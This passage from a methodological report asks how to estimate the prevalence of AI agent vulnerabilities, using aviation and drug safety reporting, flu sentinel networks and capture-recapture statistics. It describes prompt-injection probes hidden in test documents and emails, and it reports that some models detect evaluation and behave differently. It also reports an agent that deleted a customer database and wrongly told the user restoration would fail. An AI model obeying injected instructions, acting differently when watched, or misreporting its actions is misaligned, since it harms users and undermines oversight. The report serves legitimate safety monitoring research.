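Opt-in scans and incident reports are poorly suited to capture-recapture. A user whose agent has misbehaved may both run a scan and report the incident, which makes the lists positively dependent. Office workers who have never heard of a scanner may have almost no chance of being on either list. Matching records between lists would also often be impossible, because shared telemetry such as Firmis's contains no identifiers.

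A purpose-built test could do much better. The organizers would choose a fixed set of agents and freeze each one's model, tools, permissions and installed components. At least four teams would test identical copies without communicating. They would preferably use different methods, since teams that rely on the same language model to find weaknesses may miss the same ones. All teams would look for the same kinds of flaw, so any flaw absent from a team's list would be one the team had looked for and missed. Vendors could fix the live products as soon as anyone reported a problem, because the other teams would still be testing the frozen copies.

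Reviewers would then confirm each finding with a working attack and decide, by a rule set in advance, which findings count as the same. Each attack would need repeated runs because it may work only occasionally, as in one of Gandhi and colleagues' tests. A team that tried such an attack once would probably record nothing, even if it had found the right weakness.

Security competitions in which several teams attack the same agents come close to this design. But if only the first finder of a flaw gets a reward, teams will avoid flaws that others have probably found already, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. To prevent this, organizers would have to pay for duplicates too and keep them in the data.

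Even a careful test should give a range of estimates. In an invented example with two teams and 300 agents, Team A shows that 60 agents are exploitable and Team B shows that 50 are, with 25 on both lists. Together they have found 85. The estimated total depends on how much more likely Team B was to find an exploitable agent if Team A had found it than if Team A had missed it.

| Team B's chance with Team A's finds, relative to the rest | Affected agents | Share of the 300 |
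| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 90 | 30% |
| The same | 120 | 40% |
| Twice | 180 | 60% |
| Four times | 300 | 100% |

Confirmed findings include few false alarms, and both teams probably find the easiest targets first, so a ratio below 1 is unlikely. The organizers could then reasonably report that about 40% or more of these agents are exploitable, apart from random error. Drawing one of the lists at random from the whole population would make the two lists independent by design. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this with patients from a cancer registry in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*.

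The 40% would apply only to the 300 agents in the test. If their makers had volunteered them, researchers could not use the overlap between the teams' lists to learn anything about agents that were not volunteered.

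## What are voluntary reports good for if they cannot give a rate?

Aviation and medicine have relied on voluntary reports for decades. The agencies that run the main American systems warn against calculating rates from these reports, but they have found other uses for them. Some of those uses could also apply to AI agents.

### What pilots tell NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the warning only within the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists this in the background to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since 1976. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, first ran a reporting program itself. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were wary of giving sensitive information to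 the agency that could punish them, so the FAA asked NASA to take over.

NASA keeps the identities of people who file reports confidential, and the FAA offers them limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot broke it unintentionally, reported it to NASA within 10 days and had no other violation on record from the past five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify.

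The offer probably affects who reports. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 records involving drones, includes many from drone pilots who had flown somewhere without permission. They had a penalty to avoid, so they had more to gain from reporting than pilots whose drones malfunctioned but who had broken no rule.

Confidentiality makes reports harder to check. NASA removes names, employers and exact times, then destroys the originals. Until 1995 the database also left out the make and model of the aircraft, according to the FAA. Deleting the name of the MCP server from agent reports would be equivalent, and nobody could then tell when several reports involved the same server. A reporting system for agents could remove the user's name and employer but keep a fingerprint of each component, although an unusual set of private components might still identify a company.

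NASA's analysts combine reports about the same event into one record, so a near miss that two pilots and a controller describe counts once. Even so, the numbers are hard to interpret. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020 (65,656) than in 2019 (107,879), but airlines flew far less during the pandemic, so the number of reports per flight may not have fallen.

NASA warns that the several thousand altitude deviations it receives reports of each year could be over half of those that occur or only a small fraction. One area may appear to have more near collisions than another because its pilots know more about the Aviation Safety Reporting System. For such reasons, the FAA advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends.

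NASA treats the count of reports as a minimum. If 881 people report separate track deviations, at least 881 occurred. This holds only if the reports are accurate, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them. In the drone records, one pilot reported hitting either a drone or a bird. That report is good evidence that the pilot hit something, but not that it was a drone.

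### What patients and doctors report

In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination, and the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) does the same for drugs. Britain's equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme. In March 2026 the FDA launched AEMS, a platform that replaces both American systems, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Nearly all the research on such reports concerns the older systems.

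Anyone can report to VAERS, and CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that the system accepts reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that the number of reports alone is not evidence that a problem with a vaccine even exists. This is stricter than NASA's position, I think because the two systems' reports make different kinds of claims.

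Reports about agents can contain both a description of an event, such as "the agent deleted my files", and a theory about its cause, such as "this MCP server made it delete them". A pilot who reports leaving an assigned altitude is describing an event. A parent who reports a seizure after a vaccination may be right that both happened, even if the vaccine didn't cause the seizure.

Most drug reactions never reach these systems. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

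That range makes it nearly impossible to estimate the number of events from the number of reports. If 60 people report a reaction, the true number is about 330 if 82% of cases go unreported, 1,000 if 94% do and 3,000 if 98% do. There is also no reason to expect the unreported share to stay constant. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A training course could therefore raise the number of reports without any change in the drugs.

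Knowing the denominator is not enough to tell how often problems occur. The CDC usually doesn't know how many people have received a vaccine, but it did have reliable counts of Covid doses. Dividing reports by doses gives the rate at which people report problems, which depends on both how often problems occur and how often people report them.

Changes in record-keeping can also change the count. According to the VAERS data guide, the public files have included follow-up reports about the same patient, vaccine and dose since May 2025. Adding these reports made the files larger without any new events.

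### What publicity does to the count

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions that followed. There were about 6 reports a month before any media coverage, an average of 25.5 a month during a period of newspaper stories in early 2018, and an average of 79 a month over four months with television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the items did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month.

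MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect them. Some patients may instead have already had symptoms and learned from the news that they could report them. Expecting trouble doesn't make software fail, but a user who has just read about a faulty MCP server may blame it for an ordinary error, or report an earlier failure that had seemed too minor to mention.

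Publicity can have this effect even when the alarm is false. In 1998, a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues wrongly suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. According to *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, yearly MMR reports to VAERS grew from under 2,000 before the paper to over 4,000 by 2004. Other things also changed over those years, but the study found a sharp increase in reports immediately after the 1998 paper.

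Not every warning produces a surge in reports. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs for which the FDA had issued a safety alert or changed the label. Reports rose for 11 drugs and fell or stayed level for 20. Perhaps few patients hear of a label change, whereas hundreds of thousands of New Zealanders watched each of the television items. So an analyst has to check for a publicity effect case by case.

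### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug safety researchers often ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, which is a narrower question than how common the reaction is. They call this disproportionality analysis. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the common measures, including the reporting odds ratio.

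In an invented example, there are 10,030 reports of agent failures, each naming one MCP server. Some are about misdirected messages, which the agent sent to the wrong person.

| | Misdirected message | Any other failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports naming server X | a = 40 | b = 190 |
| Reports naming other servers | c = 490 | d = 9,310 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a/b) / (c/d) = (40 × 9,310) / (190 × 490) = 4.0.

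Its 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 5.7. Analysts commonly flag a combination that has at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1, so they would flag this one.

The calculation needs no count of agent runs. Each number in the table equals the number of runs, multiplied by the failure's rate per run and by the chance that someone reports it. The runs with server X appear in both a and b, so they cancel. If X's users report every kind of failure ten times as often as other people do, that cancels too. What remains is

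reporting odds ratio = ratio of failure mixes × ratio of reporting mixes.

The ratio of failure mixes compares server X with other servers on how common misdirected messages are relative to other failures. The ratio of reporting mixes compares them on how readily people report misdirected messages relative to other failures. The result is informative about the failures only if the ratio of reporting mixes is close to 1 and analysts have removed duplicates and classified failures the same way for every server.

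Suppose server X is ordinary and would have produced 10 reports of misdirected messages alongside its 190 others, for a reporting odds ratio of exactly 1. Then a popular article describes how X sent someone's salary details to a client. X's users become four times as likely to report misdirected messages and no more likely to report anything else. The database now contains 40 such reports and 190 others, the same table as before. An analyst could not tell from those four numbers whether the server or the publicity is responsible.

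Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the measure over time when publicity may have caused the signal. If the ratio was already high before the article appeared, the article didn't create the signal. If the ratio rose only afterwards, the signal is doubtful but not necessarily false, since the article may have alerted people to a real fault.

New products are especially prone to this problem. Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance*, studied British reports about a group of antidepressants after warnings about suicide culminated in a television program. The most recently marketed drug, escitalopram, had a much higher proportion of suicide reports than the others. An older drug has years of reports about other side effects, so a wave of reports about one side effect changes the proportions less. Similarly,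 an article might prompt 30 reports of misdirected messages for each of two servers, one old and one new. If the old server already had 1,000 reports, 50 of them about misdirected messages, the share would rise from 5% to 8%. If the new server had 20 reports, one of them about misdirected messages, the share would rise from 5% to 62%.

The result also depends on which servers X is compared with. If X is an email server, its failures will include more misdirected messages than those of a server that queries databases. Comparing it only with other email servers may be fairer, but X will look normal if they all misdirect messages. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cancer drugs. Many of them damage the heart, so comparing a drug only with other cancer drugs can hide a real risk. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

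Even a genuine ratio of 4 would not mean that X is four times as dangerous. If X's developer fixed half the other bugs, b would fall to 95 and the ratio would rise to 8, even though misdirected messages were as frequent as before. A server that failed ten times as often as the others in every way would have a ratio of 1. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise against using such measures to compare the safety of drugs.

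An analyst who checks 1,000 servers for 20 kinds of failure makes 20,000 comparisons. Up to about 500 could have an interval entirely above 1 by chance alone, although requiring three reports would remove many of them. Most flagged combinations might be false alarms, so someone has to read the reports behind them and look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the FDA's Sentinel, an active surveillance system.

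### What reports about agents can establish

A single report can show that a failure exists if someone else can check it. NASA passed on a warning that two aviation charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. An FAA office compared the charts, confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction without needing to know how many pilots had noticed it. Similarly, when Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, Microsoft could examine the attack directly.

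An unchecked report is weaker evidence. HHS's *what is VAERS and what does it do* mentions a false report that would still be in the database if the man who filed it had not removed it. To check a report about an agent, someone would try to reproduce the failure with the same model, tools and permissions, several times if necessary. Failing to reproduce it would not prove the report wrong, since an agent may behave differently between runs.

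Reports can also show how a failure happens, which NASA considers their main value. One drone pilot tried to check for restrictions in an app that the FAA had retired, got an error message from the link to its website, and used an aviation chart instead. The chart did not show the restricted area, and the pilot flew the drone backward over it with the main camera pointing the other way. A statistic about unauthorized flights would leave out these details, which suggest obvious repairs, such as a working link to the replacement apps.

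Reporters can be mistaken about what happened. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. An agent's explanation can also mislead its user. Replit's agent wrote that restoring the deleted database would not work, but Lemkin later restored it. A record of each tool call and its result would be better evidence than the reporter's account or the agent's.

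A cluster of reports can help testers decide which configurations to examine first. In NASA's (2013) figures on responses to its safety alerts, 27% led the recipient to act, and another 11% led to action that was not yet complete. Recipients disputed the facts in 19%. That is a useful result for a warning system that starts from unverified reports.

A list of priorities based on reports will favor popular and publicized configurations. In a hypothetical case, a widely used email agent has 50 reports from a million runs, while a hospital's scheduling agent has none from 10,000 runs because its failures look like clerical mistakes. Testers who choose what to test from these reports alone will never examine the scheduling agent. Reserving part of the testing budget for randomly chosen configurations would give them some chance of finding such failures.

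Repeat scans can give evidence of whether a fix worked, at least for the people who scanned again. Suppose 100 users have a flawed server. After the developer releases a fix, 40 update and rescan, and 36 get a clean result. The fix apparently worked for 90% of those who rescanned, but the share of all 100 who no longer have the flaw could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

The clean results may have other causes, such as users uninstalling the server or changes to the scanner's rules. If the scanner misses this flaw 30% of the time, about 12 of the 40 would get a clean result even if the update did nothing. Analysts should confirm that the updated server is still installed and rescan some copies of the old version for comparison. A scan that still finds the flaw is easier to interpret. If a working attack confirms the flaw on even one updated server, the fix is incomplete, no matter who chose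 to rescan.

### Where the comparison with aviation and medicine fails

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so reports about it can accumulate. MCP servers change quickly, and Kraishan found that many keep the same name when they change. If the 230 reports about server X covered eight versions equally, each version would have about five reports of misdirected messages, and the interval for its reporting odds ratio would run from about 1.5 to 10. By the time an analyst had enough reports to judge one version, many users would have moved to another. The model behind an agent can also change while the server stays the same.

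Patients usually notice a drug reaction such as a rash or a seizure, but a user may never learn that an agent has copied a confidential file to an attacker. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Cutroneo and colleagues note that voluntary reports are poor at detecting extra cases of common conditions such as heart disease, because few people suspect the drug. Under-reporting for agents could therefore exceed the 94% figure for drug reactions. But agents can keep detailed logs, so investigators may be able to find a failure months after everyone missed it.

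Attackers also respond to what others publish, whereas a drug's side effects don't change when a regulator describes them. An attacker can reword a malicious skill after reading how a scanner detected the last one, and reports of that attack would then fall while the attacks continued. An attacker could also send false reports about a competitor's server, or send enough of them to hide a real pattern. NASA can publish detailed accounts of pilots' mistakes with little risk that someone will copy them, but an agent reporting system might have to withhold the details of an attack until users had installed a fix.

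The biggest advantage of a scan is that it can find a weakness before it harms anyone. Aviation's ASRS offers something similar because it accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents. After one such report, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. But a pilot has to notice a hazard to report it, while a scanner can check every component on a machine and record the sound ones too. If users share complete results, analysts can calculate what fraction of scanned installations were flagged, which they can't do from reports of failures alone because those don't include the total. That fraction still covers only the people who chose to scan.

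## How would sentinel surveillance of agents work?

In sentinel surveillance, the organizer chooses the participants in advance rather than relying on whatever reports people volunteer. These sentinel sites report regularly, using a fixed protocol and a known denominator. Health agencies track influenza this way, and a network of agent users could use much of the same method, though it would share some of its weaknesses.

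### Flu reports from doctors' offices

About 4,000 outpatient health care providers in the United States belong to a network called ILINet. Each provider reports weekly how many patients came in with influenza-like illness and how many came in for any reason, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. In the 2024–25 season, they reported more than 124 million visits. Influenza-like illness means a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or a sore throat. Other viruses also cause these symptoms, so the share of patients with influenza-like illness is not the share who have flu.

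Providers count all their patients, so even a provider with no cases contributes information. CDC combines the state percentages, weighting each by population. It treats a weekly change of 0.1 percentage points or less as stable, because the figure changes by about that much on average when very little flu is circulating.

Even a small change to the case definition can make new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. Patients whose symptoms had another known cause were excluded until the 2021–22 season but are now counted. A new scanner version could have the same effect on agent data.

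ILINet's main weakness is that providers volunteer and each state recruits its own. *Differences in Regional Patterns of Influenza Activity Across Surveillance Systems* (Baltrusaitis, Vespignani and colleagues, 2019) compared regional baselines, which are thresholds based on weeks with little flu. For 2018–19, ILINet's baselines ranged from 1.1% in Alaska and the Northwest to 4.0% in Texas and its neighbors. In Flu Near You, where members of the public report their own symptoms, they ranged from 2.1% to 2.9%. About 35% of Flu Near You users with flu symptoms in the Texas region went to a doctor, compared with 20% in the Northwest. So part of the gap between regions in ILINet probably comes from differences in who visits a doctor, although Flu Near You's users are volunteers too.

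The regional differences were consistent from season to season, so comparing a region with its own past is safer than comparing it with other regions.

A site's surroundings can also affect its count. *Improving incidence estimation in practice-based sentinel surveillance networks* found that French doctors reported 6.4% fewer chickenpox cases a year for every 10 additional doctors per 100,000 inhabitants. Weighting for the local number of doctors reduced the bias. Similarly, a developer who splits the same work across three machines may have fewer MCP servers on each.

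Choosing sites carefully can matter more than having many of them. In *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012) simulated networks for Texas, where volunteer providers regularly drop out. Their method added one provider at a time, choosing whichever most improved predictions of statewide hospital admissions. With far fewer providers, the resulting networks did better than the real one. Only two of the first ten providers were in major population centers, because flu rises and falls together in the big cities, so a second city adds little information.

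That method suits early warning. For prevalence, the organizer needs to know each site's chance of selection, which calls for random sampling.

### The FDA's Sentinel system

The FDA's Sentinel uses billing information and health records that health care organizations already hold, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. Despite its name, it doesn't rely on doctors who fill in weekly reports. The organizations, called Data Partners, convert their records into a common format. An operations center then writes a query, and each partner runs it behind its own firewall and usually returns only totals.

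Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners never send direct identifiers such as names. They provide records on individuals only when a question requires it, and the FDA usually doesn't learn which partner supplied which result. Reusing data from one Sentinel project in another requires each partner's permission. These terms probably helped the FDA recruit partners. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* explains that the FDA had to persuade data holders to share voluntarily, and did so partly by letting them help create the system.

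Employers and agent makers could answer questions about agents in the same way. When someone discloses a flaw in an MCP server, the organizer could ask each partner how many machines have the flawed version, how many agent runs called it last month, and how many machines ran any agent at all. Nobody would have to upload a private tool description. But the answers would cover only what the partners log, and an agent that copied a file to an attacker might leave no record that a query would find.

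### Designing an agent network

The organizer should first write down exactly what to count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. For vulnerabilities, the question might be, "Among US companies' work computers that ran an agent in the past month, how many have an exploitable vulnerability on the first Monday of the quarter?"

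The organizer then needs a sampling frame, which is a list to draw sites from. No list of all agents exists, but companies are listed in registers, so the organizer could draw companies at random and then draw machines from each company's equipment list. Many companies have no complete inventory of their agents, so scanning the drawn machines can find agents that a sample of known agents would miss. This frame leaves out freelancers and home users. An agent maker's account list would include them, but only those who use that maker's product.

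The organizer then divides the companies into strata, such as small firms, large firms and hospitals, and recruits at random within each. If a company refuses, the organizer records the refusal and invites another from the same stratum. The organizer may need to recruit extra hospitals to have enough to study separately, and then weights their results to match hospitals' true share in the overall estimate.

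Every site scans on a date that the organizer sets, with the same scanner version, rules and language model. The scanner will slowly go out of date as new kinds of attack appear, so the organizer will eventually have to replace it. When that happens, the old and new versions should both scan the same machines for one round. If the old one flags 8% and the new one 11%, the three-point rise comes from the change of scanner. The organizer would also need an agreement with the scanner's maker. Snyk, for example, treats large-scale scanning through Agent Scan's standard interface as abuse and blocks the account.

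A scan examines components, while a probe tests what the whole agent does. To test for prompt injection, the organizer could place a hidden instruction in a test document that tells the agent to add a certain word to its summary or to open a harmless page on the organizer's server. The site must agree to such tests beforehand, and the tests should use an account without real data.

Each probe has to use the same wording and task everywhere. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which proposes following groups of agents as epidemiologists follow groups of people, notes that an agent's observed behavior may depend on its tasks, tools and instructions. Each probe also has to be repeated several times. Even then, an agent that adds a harmless word when instructed might still refuse to send a file to a stranger, so the results should name the action tested.

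Sites also have to log the number of machines selected, machines scanned, servers that users declined to start, agent runs, and tool calls. The organizer uses these counts as denominators to calculate failures per run and the share of machines affected. Reviewers check a random subset of both flagged and unflagged machines to measure the scanner's errors.

Finally, some sites should be replaced with new ones in each round, because taking part is work and can also change a site. An organizer who finds a serious flaw has to tell the owner, who will presumably fix it, so long-standing sites may become safer than the population they are meant to represent. If 8% of machines at new sites and 5% at long-standing sites are affected in the same round, participation probably explains much of the difference, and the new sites give the better estimate of prevalence.

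### Scanning a whole company

Company-wide background scanning with Agent Scan already resembles part of this design. The program reports centrally, so a security team can see results for the whole company, and employees cannot drop out of the scanning after a bad result.

Firms, rather than users, then choose whether to take part, as with Snyk's June data. Suppose 50 companies, each with 2,000 machines, install the program. Their 100,000 scans reflect only 50 decisions to take part. If machines within a firm are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05, the scans are about as informative as scans of 990 independently chosen machines, even if the 50 companies are a random sample.

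Background scanning also raises a problem of consent, because nobody is there to approve each server. Snyk's instructions for non-interactive scans require a setting that starts every configured server automatically. This avoids the gaps that cautious users create by declining servers, but it also runs commands that nobody may have checked, so Snyk recommends the setting only where someone has verified them all. The organizer of a sentinel network could skip unverified servers and count them as missing.

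### How many machines?

To estimate a prevalence p within a margin of error e, with 95% confidence, the network needs about

n = D × 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

machines. D is the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow because machines at the same firm resemble one another. To estimate 8% within two percentage points, 707 independent machines would be enough. With a design effect of 2, the number is about 1,400.

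If each firm supplies m machines and the correlation between machines in a firm is r, then D = 1 + (m − 1)r. The table uses invented figures, in which r is 0.05, recruiting a firm costs $5,000 and each machine costs another $50.

| Machines per firm | Design effect | Firms | Machines | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 707 | 707 | $3.6 million |
| 21 | 2 | 68 | 1,428 | $411,000 |
| 44 | 3.2 | 51 | 2,244 | $367,000 |
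| 200 | 11 | 39 | 7,800 | $585,000 |

Scanning more machines at each firm soon stops helping, because at this correlation the network needs at least 35 firms however many machines each supplies. The correlation could be much higher if firms copy one standard setup to every machine. At a correlation of 0.2, a network with 21 machines per firm would need about 170 firms.

A margin of two points in each of five strata, rather than only for the whole network, would need about 1,400 machines per stratum if each had the same prevalence and design effect.

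Detecting change also requires many machines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 6%, the network would need about 5,100 machines in each round, assuming a design effect of 2 and different machines every time. If three-quarters of the machines stay from one round to the next and their results in successive rounds have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,000 would be enough. This is a reason to replace sites gradually, even though participation affects the sites that stay.

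Even when the network finds no cases of a flaw, the result puts an upper limit on the flaw's prevalence. If the true prevalence is p and the test catches every case, the chance that 300 independent sites all test clean is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 clean sites put the 95% upper limit near 1%. The limit rises to about 2% if the sites are correlated enough to give a design effect of 2, or to about 1.7% if they are independent but the scanner catches only 60% of cases.

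### Adding an anchor sample to volunteer scans

An organizer who already has volunteer scans can add an anchor sample, which is a random sample drawn independently of the voluntary reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) develops this design for places such as schools, workplaces and retirement communities. Some members volunteer for testing, and staff also test a random sample drawn from a complete list of members.

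In an invented example, an agent maker has a list of 100,000 machines. The owners of 10,000 volunteer a scan, and 830 of these machines are affected. The maker then examines a random 500 of the other 90,000 and finds 20 affected, or 4%. The estimated number of affected machines is

830 + 90,000 × 20/500 = 4,430,

which is 4.4% of the total. Only the second term has sampling error. The standard error is 0.9 × √(0.04 × 0.96/500), or 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 2.9% to 6.0%. The volunteers alone would give 8.3%, with a misleadingly narrow range of 7.8% to 8.8%.

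This is the weighted sum from the beginning of the report, with a measurement in place of the unknown prevalence among people who don't share. It also gives the sharing ratio, which is nearly 2, since the volunteer data include about 18.7% of affected machines and 9.6% of unaffected ones. Neither calculation requires assumptions about why people volunteered.

Here the volunteer scans improve precision only a little, because they contain less than a fifth of the affected machines. A random sample of 500 from the whole list would have a margin of about 1.8 points instead of 1.5. To get within one point, the maker would have to examine about 1,200 non-volunteers, or about 1,600 machines if it ignored the volunteer scans. The gain is greater when volunteers include more of the cases. In one of Lyles and colleagues' simulations, about 55% of infected people volunteered, and adding the volunteers'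 results to the random sample reduced the standard deviation of the estimated case count by about 30%.

The design requires the organizer to link each result to a machine on the list, and to tell people about the random selection only after volunteering has closed. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) explains, for a campus testing program, that earlier notice could influence who volunteers. With agents, the anchor sample should also follow soon after the volunteer scans, before many machines change.

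Lyles and colleagues also assume that tests make no errors. Ge and colleagues allow for errors in the volunteer data, as long as the random sample is examined accurately. In their cancer registry, existing reports indicated possible recurrences of breast cancer. Reviewers examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients, which also helped show how often the existing reports were right.

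A random sample of 500 from all 100,000 machines would include only about four of the 830 flagged ones, too few to estimate the scanner's precision. Reviewers should therefore check a separate sample of the 830. They should draw the anchor sample from all the other 99,170 machines, including volunteers' machines that passed the scan, because the scanner may have missed flaws on those too.

### When the chosen people refuse

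Refusals can undo much of the benefit of random selection. Lyles and colleagues require the number of refusals to be negligible, which is much easier to achieve in a retirement home than among companies. In the Polish antibody study, fewer than one in five people invited to the random group took part.

The next table covers the same 500 randomly chosen machines, assuming that 4% of those whose owners agree are affected and ignoring random error.

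| Owners who refuse | Estimate if refusers could have any prevalence | Estimate if refusers are affected half to twice as often as participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 4.1% to 13.1% | 4.3% to 4.8% |
| 40% | 3.0% to 39.0% | 3.7% to 5.9% |

Inviting more people would reduce random error but leave these ranges just as wide. An organizer with a limited budget should therefore prefer a small sample with persistent follow-up to a large one with many refusals. To reduce refusals, the organizer could offer payment, a technician to run the scan, or an examination on the company's own premises.

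### What decoys measure

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to make attackers reveal themselves. An agent honeypot might be an assistant that reads an invented employee's mailbox. Since the mailbox has no real work in it, a hidden instruction in an incoming email is probably an attack.

If 50 decoy mailboxes receive 12 such emails in a month, the rate is 0.24 attempts per mailbox per month. This rate measures attacks. The decoys can't show what share of real agents are vulnerable, because the organizer chose the decoys' settings. Every attack will succeed against a deliberately weak decoy, no matter how many companies have made the same mistake.

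The two measurements can complement each other. Suppose a sentinel network finds that 8% of real email agents would obey such an instruction. If attackers treated real mailboxes like the decoys, they would succeed about twice a month for every 100 real agents. But real attackers may prefer companies with valuable data, or recognize a decoy and avoid it. Decoys also miss attacks through channels they don't have, such as a private document store, and all harm that agents cause without an attacker.

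### Behavior under observation

Employees who know that a scan is due on Monday may remove suspicious skills on Friday. The organizer can test for this by getting general consent in advance and telling only a randomly chosen half of the sites the exact date. If 5% of 1,000 warned machines and 8% of 1,000 unwarned ones are affected, the warning probably changed what people had installed.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cites evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. An agent that recognizes a probe might ignore the hidden instruction but obey a similar one in a real email, which would make agents look safer than they are. Realistic wording and irregular timing should make probes harder to recognize, and reviewers can compare the results with logs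 of ordinary work.

Keeping probes constant conflicts with keeping them realistic. Once a probe's wording becomes known, a developer can train a model to resist that exact text. The organizer could repeat some secret probes every round to measure change and add new ones to check whether the old ones have become too easy.

### Privacy and who could run it

A list of companies with unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. Under an arrangement like the FDA's Sentinel, each company could keep the details and send the organizer only totals. Even totals can identify a company if it is the only large hospital in its stratum, so the organizer would have to merge small strata before publishing. Reviewers would still need to examine the components themselves, which they could do on the company's premises.

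Agent makers have the best lists of users and could draw an anchor sample fairly cheaply, but they have an interest in low figures, while scanner companies have an interest in high ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that regulations and standards usually make the companies that develop, provide or deploy AI mainly responsible for monitoring, but that effective monitoring also needs outside auditors and researchers. The FDA contracted a private organization to operate Sentinel. A similar organization could draw the sample from agent makers' lists, fix the protocol before seeing any data and publish the results whatever they were.

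Public agencies may lack the money to run sentinel surveillance alone. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), which concerns medical AI, reports that the FDA has acknowledged it lacks the resources to significantly expand its device monitoring. The institute argues that private companies need enough incentive to take part. For agent users, incentives could include a free security review and confidentiality.

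Compulsory participation would reduce refusals. CDC relies on volunteers for ILINet, but US hospitals must report certain flu data to take part in federal health programs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyze the data. A sentinel protocol could provide a method for the agents the Act covers.

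Other researchers have begun to borrow from public health. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* tested its cohort design in a virtual world, so its results show what the design can estimate rather than how deployed agents behave. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues divide the course of AI incidents into six phases, as epidemiologists do with epidemics. For self-driving vehicles, the phases they inferred from the AI Incident Database agreed with those from California's mandatory reports only slightly more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This result favors collecting data by a fixed rule, even in a small population.

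Drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found a lack of information sharing and repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies. A national network would have to overcome both problems. A large employer that already has a complete list of its machines could run an anchor sample now, though the result would apply only to that employer.

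## What can AI incident databases say about how often agents fail?

No one has built a sentinel network for agents yet, so the main public record of their failures is a handful of incident databases. These contain events that a scan of components would miss, such as Replit's deletion of a customer's database. But a case usually enters them only after a journalist, researcher or company chooses to publish it, and the databases don't count agent runs where nothing went wrong.

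### How a case gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in news articles they happened to read, and human editors group the articles into incidents. The OECD's monitor is largely automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor's data come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

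A third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes public submissions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that AIAAIC and AIID had only six data fields in common. AIAAIC's entries include controversies that are incidents under only some definitions, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator.

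| Database | What it includes | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
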